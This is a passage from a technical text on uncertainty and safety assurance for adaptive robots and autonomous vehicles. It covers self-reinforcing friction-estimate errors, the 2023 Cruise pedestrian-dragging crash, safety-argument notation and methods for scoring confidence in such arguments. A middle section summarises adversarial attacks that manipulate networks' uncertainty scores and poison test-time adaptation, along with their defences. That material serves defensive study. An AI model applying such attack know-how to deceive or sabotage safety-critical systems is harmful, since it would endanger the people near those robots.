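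Another remedy is to plan so that the fallback is needed less often. An ordinary planner ignores the filter, so it may repeatedly propose actions that the filter overrides with an emergency manoeuvre. Shielding-aware planning, developed by Hu and colleagues, takes the filter into account. The planner builds a tree of possible futures, as in dual control, works out where the filter would intervene in each, and counts those interventions against a plan when it compares plans. A warehouse robot with such a planner would slow down before a blind corner instead of arriving at 2 m/s and braking hard.

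Hu and colleagues tested this in simulated overtaking and at a simulated intersection, using 50 recorded human driving paths for each. The planner's average score for the whole drive was at least 16% better than that of a planner that used the same filter and predictions but only a penalty for coming too close. In the overtaking test, it also triggered the filter less often. The improvement was in efficiency, not safety, because the same filter protected both planners.

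Their filter used a known model of the vehicles, and they assumed that the robot could observe the other car accurately. If the filter were learned, a planner that looks for routes without interventions would also find routes where the filter stays inactive because its V is wrong. For example, if the filter treats an oily aisle as dry, the planner predicts no emergency braking there and may choose that aisle over one known to be wet.

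## Attacks on the estimators and errors that reinforce themselves

A robot's wrong estimate can persist because it influences where the robot drives, how it brakes, what it records and what it trains on. Each of these can keep evidence of the error from reaching the software. For example, a planner may favour the aisles where its friction estimate is too high. An attacker can cause such errors deliberately, but they can also arise without an attack.

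### How an error survives the adaptation loop

Suppose a contractor has polished the floor of aisle 7. It still looks like dry concrete, so all five friction networks estimate μ at 0.40, although the true value is 0.20. The robot subtracts its calibrated margin of 0.08, gets a lower bound of 0.32, and drives at up to 1.94 m/s where people walk.

On a normal delivery the robot brakes gently, at 1.5 m/s². The polished floor can supply 0.2 × 9.81 = 1.96 m/s², so the wheels grip and the robot stops exactly as it would on dry concrete. The stop shows only that μ is at least 1.5/9.81, or 0.15. The error then passes through the whole loop:

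1. Monitor records a stop without slip.
2. Analyse finds no difference between the predicted and the actual stop, so it does not look for a fault.
3. Plan calculates that a test brake is worth nothing, because the networks agree. It routes more deliveries through the aisle.
4. The software saves each gentle stop as a training example. It has no measured value of μ, so it uses its own estimate of 0.40 as the label. After 200 such stops, the retrained networks agree even more closely.
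5. The Legitimate step simulates the robot with a μ of 0.40 and approves the new networks.

The error bound can shrink too. If the software adds the 200 stops to its 99 calibration stops, each of the 200 appears to have zero error. For 90% coverage, the margin is the 270th smallest of the 299 overestimates. If the original errors are unchanged and follow a normal distribution around zero, the margin falls from 0.08 to about 0.03. The lower bound on μ rises to 0.37, and the robot may drive at its full 2 m/s. The software still reports 90% coverage, although the robot has never measured the friction of the polished floor. When someone steps out and the robot brakes hard, it takes 1.02 m to stop, which exceeds the permitted 0.6 m.

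The error lasts because gentle braking produces the same record whether μ is 0.2 or 0.4. In general, a wrong belief can sustain itself if it leads to actions a whose results z are equally likely under the wrong value and the true one:

P(z | a, θ_wrong) = P(z | a, θ_true).

A single hard stop would break this equality, so a robot that often has to brake hard would soon discover the polish. An estimate that is too low can also persist if the robot avoids the aisle, but that mostly wastes time. Li and colleagues describe a related danger in robots whose cameras follow a vision-language model's suggestions, because the model may assign high confidence to something the current image does not support.

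No published accident appears to involve a physical robot going through this whole cycle, including retraining. The best-documented case of a vehicle acting on a wrong model of its situation involves only the first part of the cycle.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her at 8.3 m/s and stopped. It then began to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 6 m.

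The engineering firm Exponent investigated the technical cause, and Cruise (2024) released its findings in redacted form. Just before the impact, the car's software was tracking the pedestrian only intermittently, and the laser scanners had only her raised leg in view. The collision detector relied on the most recent object track, which wrongly placed her beside the car. It therefore registered a side impact, and the car was programmed to respond by pulling over. If it had registered a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but the software did not recognize this because of an error in its map. The car moved off 0.05 seconds after stopping.

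Other sensor data contradicted the software's conclusion that this was a side impact. A camera on the left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Two seconds after the car moved off, the resistance of her body triggered the traction control. The car finally stopped because a much simpler check compared the rotation of the four wheels and treated the mismatch as a fault. Otherwise, it might have dragged her for up to 30 m, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024).

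Koopman says the car behaved as if it had forgotten the pedestrian, although it had just recorded another vehicle hitting her a few feet away. He argues that, because of that collision, the car should have stayed still until a remote operator approved any movement. Exponent likewise concludes that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating. The two accounts differ more on the car's first impact with her. Exponent thinks this impact may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the other vehicle's collision, while Koopman stresses that braking the moment she landed in the lane would have prevented it. He also advises readers to assume that the reports written for Cruise show the company in the best possible light.

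The robotaxi did not retrain itself. Cruise's engineers corrected the fault with a software update, which Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) describes as a change to the collision detector in 950 vehicles. The accident therefore shows how a wrong belief can lead to a harmful action and persist despite contrary sensor data, but not how it gets into training data. A self-adaptive car that labelled its own recordings could have added the error to its training data by saving the event as a side impact.

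Such a car could not have relied on experience to correct the fault either. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet had driven a little over 5 million miles, and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance is between 5% and 39%. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, later analysed 2,759 reports about how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians and after collisions. According to its *ODI Resume* (2025), only five involved a collision between a Cruise car and a pedestrian, which is far too few to train or test a network's response.

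### What an attacker might want

An attacker who raises a robot's uncertainty estimate can make it stop, slow down or keep testing. If five marks on the floor each trigger a 4 s test brake, a 30 s route takes 50 s. Staff tired of false alarms may then loosen the threshold, which also suppresses real warnings.

Lowering the uncertainty lets an existing error go unnoticed. Similarly, entropy minimisation can make a camera network more confident when it misclassifies a pallet as free floor.

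An attacker can also corrupt the data that the robot uses to update its network. This changes the network itself, so the error remains after the attack ends.

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, attacked the uncertainty scores of networks that classify photographs. They made tiny changes to the images that lowered the networks' confidence in correct labels and raised it in wrong ones. The labels the networks chose stayed the same, so an operator who monitors only accuracy would not notice the attack. It worked on ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and the networks' ordinary class probabilities. In one version the attacker had complete knowledge of the network, and in the other the attacker could only send it images and read the labels.

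With the strongest changes tested, one network, EfficientNet, got about 20% of its most confident predictions wrong. It mislabels about 22% of all the images, so picking its most confident answers became hardly better than picking at random. The attack's main limitation is that the attacker has to know the correct label of every image. Galil and El-Yaniv left networks that estimate a number, such as friction, to future work.

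Ledda and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, studied attackers who want to manipulate a network's uncertainty estimate, whether or not its prediction is right, because another program or a human operator relies on that estimate. They tested networks that classify whole images and networks that label every pixel. The second task is similar to a robot marking free floor. Attacks aimed only at the uncertainty manipulated it more effectively than attacks that also had to cause a wrong label. They point out that high uncertainty is an unreliable sign of an attack, since an attacker who knows about the check can also lower the uncertainty.

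Like the adversarial tests of the sticker detectors, these attacks changed digital images. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published physical attack on a robot's uncertainty score. A physical object would have to work from many angles and distances and in changing light, whereas a digital attack can adjust each image separately. The experiments show that the scores are fragile, but not that someone on the warehouse floor could exploit this. A saboteur may not need such precision, because ordinary spilled oil already makes all five friction networks agree on a wrong value.

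### Poisoned updates

Attackers can exploit test-time adaptation because it often processes images in batches, and every image in a batch can influence the labels of the others. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu et al., 2023) manipulated 5% of the images in a batch to make the network mislabel another, unchanged image. Over 92% of the targeted attacks succeeded on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs. This attack does not work on a network that does not adapt, because one image cannot affect how it labels another.

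How far this applies to a robot depends on what the attacker can know and control. *MedBN* (2024), which proposes a defence, mainly considers an attacker who knows the network, the update method, the defence, the other images in the batch and their correct labels. This is a good stress test, but few real attackers would know so much. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) considers a more realistic setting, in which attackers and ordinary users send images to the same network, and measures the damage by the errors on the ordinary users' images.

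A robot takes its own pictures, so an attacker has to influence what is in front of the camera or break into the software. If a robot records 10 images a second and adapts in batches of 200, one second in front of a manipulated poster would supply 5% of a batch. That would be easy to arrange, but Wu and colleagues' result does not show that a printed poster would work.

Poisoning a friction network could be much simpler. If the robot always brakes on the same strip of floor to measure friction, someone could keep that strip dry while the rest of the aisle is wet. The measurements would be correct, but the network would overestimate friction on the rest of the aisle. A cleaner who wipes only that strip could cause the same error by accident.

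### What the defences achieve

Limiting the robot's conclusions to what its braking had physically demonstrated would have prevented the error on the polished floor. Braking at deceleration a without slipping shows only that μ is at least a/g. Engineers can therefore let the software raise its lower bound for an unfamiliar floor only as far as the hardest stop made there without slipping justifies. After 200 gentle stops, the bound in aisle 7 would still be 0.15, and the robot could drive at no more than 1.33 m/s. To justify a bound of 0.32, it would have to brake at 3.1 m/s² at least once, and the wheels would slip on the polish when it tried.

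Like the trustworthiness checker, this limit needs data that do not come from the network, such as an accelerometer reading. A safety barrier that uses the same friction estimate does not check it independently. The wheel comparison in the Cruise car was independent of the object tracking, and it may have shortened the dragging from 30 m to 6 m. But it took effect only about four seconds after the car started moving, and one accident is not enough to tell how often such a check would work.

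Limits on updates contain the damage from an attack without detecting it. Under the limit of 0.05 on any total rise in μ, poisoned data can raise an estimate of 0.20 to at most 0.25. The robot's predicted stopping distance from 2 m/s is then 0.82 m, but it needs 1.02 m. Engineers can add a margin to cover this 20 cm error, which is smaller than the 51 cm error that an estimate of 0.40 would cause. There appear to be no published tests of such limits against deliberate poisoning on a physical robot.

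Screening the update data is difficult. In batch normalisation, the network rescales its internal values using statistics of the whole batch. *MedBN* protects this step by replacing the average with the median. If 19 images give a value of 1 and a manipulated one gives 21, the average rises to 2, but the median stays at 1. This works as long as the manipulated values are a minority.

On the polished floor, however, the correct measurement is in the minority. If the robot brakes hard and measures a μ of 0.20, the software compares this with 200 stops labelled 0.40. The median is still 0.40, and a filter that discards outliers would delete the only real evidence. A defence against poisoning can therefore make a self-reinforcing error last longer. Engineers can avoid this by screening measurements by how the robot obtained them rather than by whether they agree with the rest. One hard stop with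 a working accelerometer should outweigh any number of gentle stops labelled by the network.

They can also let one measurement make the robot more cautious but require several, from different places and times, to make it less cautious. This protects people better than it protects the delivery schedule, because an attacker can slow the robot down by faking a single measurement.

Another approach is to make the uncertainty scores themselves harder to attack. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) identifies only one earlier work that proposed defences. That work proposed two: one trains the network on images altered to make its confidence as wrong as possible, and the other adjusts the scores afterwards by spreading low ones over a higher range. The 2024 paper also reports that nearly all research on these attacks had dealt with aleatory uncertainty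 from single networks, although Galil and El-Yaniv had already attacked ensembles and dropout. Defences for the epistemic scores that many robots use have therefore received little study.

The adaptation loop can also account for known security weaknesses. Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, built a tool for this and used a quadcopter as their example. The tool generates attack-fault trees, which break an accident down into the technical faults and attacks that could cause it. In one scenario, the drone crashes into a person because control messages get lost, either through a poor connection or because an attacker floods the receiver with traffic. A model checker calculates the risk, and the Plan step can respond by switching components on or off, for instance to make the drone fly back to its starting point.

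A workshop with experts supported the tool's practical relevance, and timing tests showed that it can generate the trees fast enough to use during operation. Neither the workshop nor the tests measured how many attacks the tool would prevent. It estimates the likelihood of an attack from public databases of software vulnerabilities, which would not list a case such as a wet aisle with a dry test strip.

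When these checks fail, the robot needs a fallback that does not depend on the belief that may be wrong. Cruise's pull-over was meant to reduce risk after a collision, but the software chose it using the same faulty track that had caused the wrong conclusion. Koopman recommends that a car stay where it is after a collision until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath, and wait briefly for a remote operator. In San Francisco, an operator had a video connection within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving by then.

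For the warehouse robot, such a fallback could be a fixed speed limit of 1.08 m/s, at which the robot can stop within 0.6 m even on oil. The limit does not depend on a friction estimate, so an attacker cannot weaken it by causing errors in the networks' estimates. An attacker who can trigger the limit at will can still lengthen a 30 s route to 56 s.

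## Putting the uncertainty into a safety argument

At 1.08 m/s the warehouse robot can stop within 0.6 m even on oil, so a safety argument for that speed needs little more than brake tests and the assumption that no floor is more slippery than oil. If the robot drives faster because a network estimates good friction, the argument also has to cover the chance that the estimate is wrong. Engineers then need to know both how often the estimate is wrong and how sure they can be of that figure.

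### Goal Structuring Notation

Gaps in an argument are hard to spot in long prose, so engineers often draw safety arguments as diagrams. The usual notation is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). According to Weaver, Despotou and colleagues, in *Combining Software Evidence*, a structured notation lets developers work out which items of evidence they need and lets reviewers judge whether the evidence is complete. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe the elements:

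- A goal is a claim, such as "the robot stops before it reaches anyone".
- A strategy explains how several smaller goals together support a larger one.
- A solution is an item of evidence, such as a test report.
- Context states the conditions under which a claim applies.
- An assumption is something the argument relies on without proving it.
- A justification gives the reason for a choice.

In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), engineers start from one top goal and divide it until evidence can support each part directly. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) includes a case study of an underwater robot that follows pipes or cables while avoiding obstacles. Its engineers used GSN together with bowtie diagrams, which show a hazard's causes on one side, its consequences on the other, and the barriers in between.

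A short argument for the warehouse robot might look like this:

- Goal 1: Where people walk, the robot fails to stop in time at most once in a million hours.
  - Context: One building, loads up to 200 kg, version 12 of the friction network.
  - Justification: The operator's risk assessment sets this target.
  - Strategy: Multiply the rate of hard stops by the chance that the friction bound is wrong and the chance that the safety barrier fails.
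    - Goal 2: The robot makes at most ten hard stops an hour. Solution: six months of driving logs.
    - Goal 3: The true μ is below the robot's lower bound in at most 1% of hard stops. Solution: test stops. Assumption: floors and loads in operation resemble those in the tests.
    - Goal 4: The barrier fails at most once in 100,000 demands. Solution: the manufacturer's reliability analysis.
    - Goal 5: The barrier is no more likely to fail when the friction bound is wrong. Solution: a design review and braking tests on oil.

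Goal 3 is stricter than the 90% coverage the robot got by subtracting 0.08 from each estimate. Suppose 99% coverage requires a margin of 0.12. An estimate of 0.40 then gives a lower bound of 0.28, and the robot can drive at 1.8 m/s and should still stop within 0.6 m.

### When two barriers share an estimate

With the figures in the argument, the rate of dangerous events is

10 per hour × 0.01 × 0.00001 = 10⁻⁶ per hour.

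If the robot ran day and night, that would be one event in 114 years. The multiplication is valid only if Goal 5 is true, which depends on how the barrier works.

Suppose the barrier is a laser scanner that triggers full braking, bypassing the planner, whenever anything comes within a fixed 1.7 m. The robot can stop within that distance from 1.8 m/s, even on oil. The scanner doesn't use the friction network, so a wrong friction estimate does not affect it. But it also stops the robot whenever someone stands near its path, and the operator may complain about lost time. To avoid this, the software could adjust the protective distance to suit the floor. Where the lower bound on μ is 0.28, the distance shrinks to 0.6 m, and most of the unnecessary stops disappear.

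On the polished floor of aisle 7, however, where the networks estimate 0.40 but the true μ is 0.2, the robot needs 0.83 m to stop. The planner brakes too late because its friction bound is wrong, and the scanner brakes too late because its protective distance comes from the same bound. The factor of 0.00001 no longer applies, and the rate may approach

10 per hour × 0.01 = 0.1 per hour,

or one event every ten hours. It would be somewhat lower in practice, because some errors are small and some stops have room to spare. The diagram of the argument looks the same in both designs, and so does the scanner's reliability certificate.

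A shared estimate is only one way the planner and the scanner can lose their independence. They also use the same brakes and tyres, so a worn brake can make both fail. A design review for Goal 5 should therefore trace every input and part they share, including stored values such as the map.

Goal 4 can also cover less than it seems to. A manufacturer's figure of one failure in 100,000 demands would typically cover only faults in the scanner. It would not include cases where a person steps out of a doorway 0.8 m ahead on the polished floor and the robot hits them even though the scanner works and triggers at once. If that happens in one demand out of 1,000, the dangerous rate is 10⁻⁴ per hour, however reliable the electronics are.

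### How many stops support a claim

If a friction bound is wrong with probability p at each hard stop, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent stops is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is at most some limit, engineers need enough stops that a network at the limit would pass by luck at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

For the 1% in Goal 3, n is 299. For at most one violation in 1,000 stops, n is 2,995, which takes about 300 hours at ten stops an hour. In general, n is approximately 3/p. If one violation occurs during the test, the robot needs about 4,740 stops in all to support the claim of at most one violation in 1,000.

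The calculation relies on several assumptions:

- The stops are independent. If the robot makes 100 nearly identical stops on each of 30 days, the 3,000 stops may be worth little more than 30, which support a limit of only about 10%.
- The mix of floors, loads and speeds in the test matches the mix in operation.
- The network, the robot and the building stay the same throughout the test and afterwards.
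- The engineers notice every violation. Gentle stops don't count, because they can't reveal that μ is below the bound.
- The engineers fix the length of the test beforehand and count every stop.

A test that allows no violations is also hard for a good network to pass. If the network's true violation rate is one in 2,000 stops, half the claimed rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 stops without a violation. For a 90% chance of passing, its true rate has to be about 28 times lower than the claimed rate.

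Testing cannot support the top goal directly. A direct test would need three million hours without a dangerous event, which is 342 years for one robot or about three and a half years for a fleet of 100. Testing goal 4 would need 300,000 demands on the scanner without a failure. Engineers therefore divide the top goal into parts that they can test or analyse separately. The safety argument then depends heavily on the independence claim that lets them multiply the results.

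### An error probability for each output

Goal 3 uses one error rate for all hard stops, although the network may be much worse on wet floors than on dry ones. Michael Kläs and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering developed the uncertainty wrapper, which treats the network as a black box and adds a separate model around it to give each output its own error probability.

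The wrapper first groups situations by conditions that affect the network's accuracy, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens for a camera, usually with a decision tree. Engineers then count the errors in each group on data the network was not trained on, and calculate an upper confidence limit for the error rate. Suppose the friction bound is wrong in two of 500 stops on dry floors and in three of 60 on wet floors. The observed rates are 0.4% and 5%, but the upper limits at 95% confidence are 1.3% and 12%. In operation, the wrapper checks which group the current situation belongs to and attaches that group's limit to the output.

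A second part of the wrapper estimates the chance that the robot is outside the conditions for which engineers built the network, for example because it has entered another building. If that chance is 2%, and the wrapper counts every output outside those conditions as wrong, the error limit on a dry floor rises to

1 − (1 − 0.013)(1 − 0.02) = 3.3%.

Split conformal prediction adjusts the margin around an estimate to meet a fixed error rate. A wrapper adjusts the stated error rate and leaves the output unchanged, so it is useful for labels such as "pedestrian", which have no margin to widen. In 2020, Kläs and Lisa Jöckel examined how the parts of a wrapper affect the quality of its error probabilities, using pedestrian detection for automated driving as their applied case.

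The limits are useful in a safety argument because they come from counted errors rather than the network's own confidence. But each limit is an average over its group. If nobody included oil as a condition, an oily floor that looks dry gets the 1.3% limit for dry floors. The limits also apply to single outputs, so they do not give the probability of several errors in a row.

### Arguing that the network was developed properly

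Test results alone do not show that engineers tested for the right thing. AMLAS, which stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a method from the University of York that extends the argument to the whole development of a network. It has six stages, and for each one it supplies a GSN pattern with blanks to fill in. For the friction network, the stages would be:

1. Scoping. Engineers describe the robot, the building, the hazard and the network's role in it.
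2. Requirements. They translate "stop within 0.6 m" into a requirement on the network, such as a lower bound that holds in 99% of hard stops on every type of floor.
3. Data. They show that the training and test data include the relevant floors, loads and tyres.
4. Learning. They justify the type of network and the way they trained it.
5. Verification. They test the finished network on separate data, independently of the people who developed it.
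6. Deployment. They test it on the robot's own computer and set up monitors for the assumptions made earlier.

Paterson and colleagues apply the method to a road-sign detector. In the verification stage, they add artificial fog to the test images until the detector no longer meets its requirement, then compare that level of fog with the level they expect on the road. In the deployment stage, the car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the network's weights less precisely. This makes the network in the car slightly different from the one they tested, so they repeat the verification on that computer.

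Engineers have also applied AMLAS to real projects. One team used all six stages for a system that raises wildfire alerts, and built the argument around the hazards of missing a real emergency and reporting a false one. An independent group used it for a car's emergency braking for pedestrians and found that the requirements and the driving context mattered a great deal. Clinical use of a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer revealed that it can detect cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard the original analysis had missed.

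These cases show that teams can carry out the method and that it can reveal problems, but not that systems with an AMLAS argument have fewer accidents. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating the method, and they list how to choose precise safety metrics and how to justify the data as open questions. AMLAS also deals mainly with networks that engineers train before deployment, so if a robot retrains its own network, engineers would have to reopen several stages after each update.

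### Expressing how sure the assessor is

"At most one violation in 1,000" is a claim about the robot. The "95% confidence" attached to it means that a network that exceeds this rate would fail the test at least 95% of the time. To state how likely the claim is to be true, an assessor needs a further step, and researchers have proposed three main methods for it.

The Bayesian method starts with a probability distribution over possible violation rates and updates it with the data. If the assessor first treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and the robot makes n stops with s violations, the expected rate becomes (s + 1)/(n + 2). After 3,000 stops without a violation, the expected rate is 0.03%, and there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 0.1%. This agrees with the earlier calculation, but the starting distribution can strongly affect the result when there is little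 data.

Bayesian updating also shows a limit of testing. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the robot will encounter oil, and none of the tests involved oil. After 3,000 good stops that chance is still 10%, because the stops are equally likely whether or not oil turns up later. To cover a whole argument, analysts can build a Bayesian network, in which each claim has a probability that depends on the claims below it. They must supply all of these conditional probabilities, often from judgement.

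Dempster–Shafer theory allows an assessor to leave part of the belief uncommitted. Suppose a floor is dry, wet or oily, and the evidence supports "dry" with a weight of 0.6 and "wet or oily" with 0.1, leaving 0.3 uncommitted. The belief in "dry" is then 0.6, and its plausibility, which is 1 minus the belief in the alternatives, is 0.9. The gap between the two represents missing knowledge, which a single probability would not show.

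The difficulty comes when an assessor combines sources. Dempster's rule multiplies their weights, discards the contradictory combinations and scales up the rest to sum to 1. If a camera gives "dry" 0.99 and "wet" 0.01, while a second sensor gives "oily" 0.99 and "wet" 0.01, the only combination left is "wet", so the rule gives "wet" a belief of 1, although each source gave it only 0.01. Lotfi Zadeh, a computer scientist, published this kind of counterexample decades ago. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) take the many alternative rules proposed since then as a sign that the details are unsettled.

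Subjective logic, developed by Audun Jøsang, divides an opinion about a claim into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. With r observations for the claim and s against it,

b = r/(r + s + W), d = s/(r + s + W), u = W/(r + s + W).

The prior weight W, usually 2, sets how much evidence it takes to reduce the uncertainty. The same success rate gives different opinions for different amounts of data:

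| Stops within the bound | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 95 of 100 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Each opinion corresponds to a Bayesian distribution over success rates, which is narrower for the 100 stops. Opinions are useful mainly because there are rules for combining them from one claim to the next without handling the distributions directly.

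Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, apply this to a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106, so b is 0.956, d is 0.043 and u is only 0.0008. They consider this too certain because the formula counts observations but doesn't account for how well the data represent real roads, so they add uncertainty by hand. The correction is sensible, but its size is a judgement, and that judgement may affect the result more than the test data from the 2,440 cones.

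The formula also mixes up two quantities that a safety argument needs to keep apart: the success rate and the probability that this rate is high enough. A belief of 0.956 is almost exactly the share of cones that the network found, and it doesn't change with the share that the safety claim requires. For the same data, the Bayesian distribution gives a probability of about 93% that the network finds at least 95% of cones, 18% that it finds at least 96%, and almost zero that it finds 99%. A result of 95 good stops out of 100 gives a belief of 0.93, but it is strong evidence against Goal 3, because five or more violations in 100 would occur only about 0.3% of the time if the friction bound were wrong in 1% of stops. Assessors can avoid this mistake by stating the required rate in the claim and calculating the probability that the network meets it.

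### Doubts that test data do not measure

Herd and Simon Burton had earlier asked which uncertainties about a learned component can be quantified. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) defines assurance uncertainty as missing knowledge about whether a safety argument is complete and valid. One form is the unknown difference between the failure rate engineers estimate and the rate in operation.

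That difference can be large even when the counting is accurate. Suppose the friction bound is wrong in 0.1% of stops on dry floors and 5% on wet ones. If 10% of stops are on wet floors, the overall rate is 0.59%, and Goal 3 holds. If a leaking roof raises that share to 60%, the overall rate rises to 3.04%, even though the network and its test results are the same.

Burton and Herd use a scale by the economist Sheila Dow to sort such doubts. Applied to the friction argument, its first four levels are:

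1. Aleatory uncertainty, such as the scatter of μ from one stop to the next. A variance describes it.
2. Doubt about a measured figure. A confidence interval describes it, and more stops make the interval narrower.
3. Doubt about whether the evidence is complete, for example because nobody tested on oil. Assessors may be able to express it as a subjective probability or a Dempster–Shafer belief.
4. Doubt about whether the engineers understand the situation at all. A single μ may not describe the braking of a robot with one damaged wheel, and no amount of data analysed in terms of μ would show this.

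Burton and Herd rate each level separately by how much information is available, from full knowledge to ignorance. An argument deserves high confidence only if the uncertainty is mild at all four levels. Three thousand good stops reduce the uncertainty at the second level but provide little evidence about the last two. According to Burton and Herd, the difference between estimated and actual failure rates is particularly sensitive to those last two levels. They conclude that a sound safety argument for machine learning needs both numerical evidence and qualitative reasoning, and that engineers have to keep refining it after deployment.

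### The case against confidence formulas

Some researchers go further and calculate a single confidence figure for the top goal from figures for all the evidence below it. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, NASA report, 2016; shorter version in *Safety Science*, 2017) examined 12 such techniques. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, and one used a weighted average. Graydon and Holloway slightly changed the original examples and found implausible results for nine techniques. Of the other three, two had no worked example to reproduce and one had none that they could usefully alter.

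One technique, based on Dempster–Shafer theory, calculates how sufficient the evidence is for claiming that a system has dealt with all its hazards. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with 21 hazards:

| Evidence | Sufficient | Insufficient | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good for all hazards | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| Nearly worthless for one hazard | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| The same, with 19 other hazards counted as one | 0.079 | 0.053 | 0.868 |
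| Good for all hazards, but a bad operating record | 0.777 | 0.127 | 0.096 |

When the evidence for one hazard becomes very weak, the score hardly changes, because the evidence for the other 20 outweighs it. An assessor who requires a score of at least 0.75 would still accept the system. If the engineers list 19 of the hazards as one, the score falls to 0.079, although the system and the evidence are the same. In a friction argument, listing every dry aisle separately could likewise hide the lack of evidence about oil.

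Another technique gave about 90% confidence that a system was safe if the assessor was 99.9% confident that the hazard list was complete. It still gave 86% if the assessor was only 0.1% confident in the list. A third technique used a questionnaire about the people who had prepared the list. Two engineers known to be incompetent could score very highly on it if they worked independently and had documented training.

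Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence in favour of the techniques. For one technique, 31 master's students assessed sample arguments, but the developers apparently used the same answers to set its parameters and to test it. For another, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed after a presentation that it would lead to more accurate assessments. Nobody had compared confidence scores with later accidents. Graydon and Holloway do not reject the underlying probability theory, but they conclude that nobody should use these scores to decide whether to put a critical system into service until there is much stronger evidence. They suggest testing whether different assessors reach similar figures, whether equally good arguments for the same system get similar scores, and whether systems with low scores have more accidents.

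### Checking the logic before calculating

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of the implausible results come from applying formulas to arguments that are already unsound. In their method, Assurance 2.0, assessors first look for reasons why each claim might be false, then check that the smaller claims imply the larger one, and only then assign probabilities. They would reject an argument with worthless evidence for one hazard, or with 0.1% confidence in its hazard list, before calculating anything. If they did calculate, they would multiply confidence in the hazards by confidence in the list. If confidence in the hazards is 90%, the result is 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85%, and about 0.1% when confidence in the list is 0.1%.

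This handles the most absurd cases, but it relies on people to find the weak claim before anyone calculates. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that their formulas are not very sensitive to one weak claim among many. Where claims cover separate parts of a problem, one variant of their method averages them, so 95% and 50% give 72.5%. Replacing the first claim with ten smaller ones at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. They consider this example contrived, because splitting a test campaign into ten parts also lowers the confidence that each part can support. That is true for statistical evidence. If engineers divide 3,000 good stops among ten aisles, each aisle has only 300, which support a limit of 1% instead of 0.1%. But an expert's score of 95% for "dry floors" doesn't automatically fall when someone divides the claim by aisle.

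When claims may be related, a cautious alternative is to add up the doubts. If an assessor has 95% confidence in Goal 3, 90% in Goal 5 and 99% in each of Goals 2 and 4, the doubts are 5, 10, 1 and 1 percentage points, so the confidence that all four are true is at least 83%. This bound holds however the doubts are related, but it soon becomes useless in a large argument, falling to zero for 100 claims at 99% each. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore no longer recommend the method for general use, though they still find it helpful for finding parts of an argument that need a closer look.

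Bloomfield and Rushby also give historical reasons for and against using numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people understood "fair chance" differently, which contributed to a major failure. Before the *Challenger* disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were far too low, although engineers had serious doubts about the seals in cold weather. In the interviews and surveys that Bloomfield and Rushby cite, few practitioners are very enthusiastic about confidence scores. The new method avoids the old counterexamples, but that is not evidence that assessors using it would arrive at similar or accurate figures, so Graydon and Holloway's three tests apply to it as well.

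Burton and Herd describe a qualitative alternative in which engineers keep a separate confidence argument beside the safety argument. For each item of evidence, each context and each step of reasoning, they give the grounds for believing it, list the remaining doubts, and explain why those doubts are acceptable. In the entry for the test stops, they might note that the robot made them all in summer, on worn tyres, and never on oil. A reviewer could then ask for tests in winter, but could not tell from a score of 0.93 what to do next. The method's weakness is that reviewers may disagree about whether the listed doubts are acceptable.

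Numbers are most useful for finding out which doubt matters. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for the overall risk R that takes into account the chance of the argument being wrong:

R = P × R_right + (1 − P) × R_wrong,

where P is the confidence in the argument, R_right is the risk if it is correct and R_wrong is the risk if it is not. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the scanner and the friction bound are independent. The rate of dangerous events is 10⁻⁶ per hour if they are and 0.1 if they are not, so

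R = 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001 per hour.

That is one event in about six weeks of continuous operation. Nearly all of this risk comes from the 1% doubt about independence, so more braking tests would hardly change the result. To bring R down to 2 × 10⁻⁶, the assessor would have to be 99.999% sure of independence, and no design review can justify that much confidence while the friction software still sets the scanner's protective distance. It is better to go back to the fixed 1.7 m and accept the unnecessary stops.

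## Keeping the safety argument valid after each adaptation

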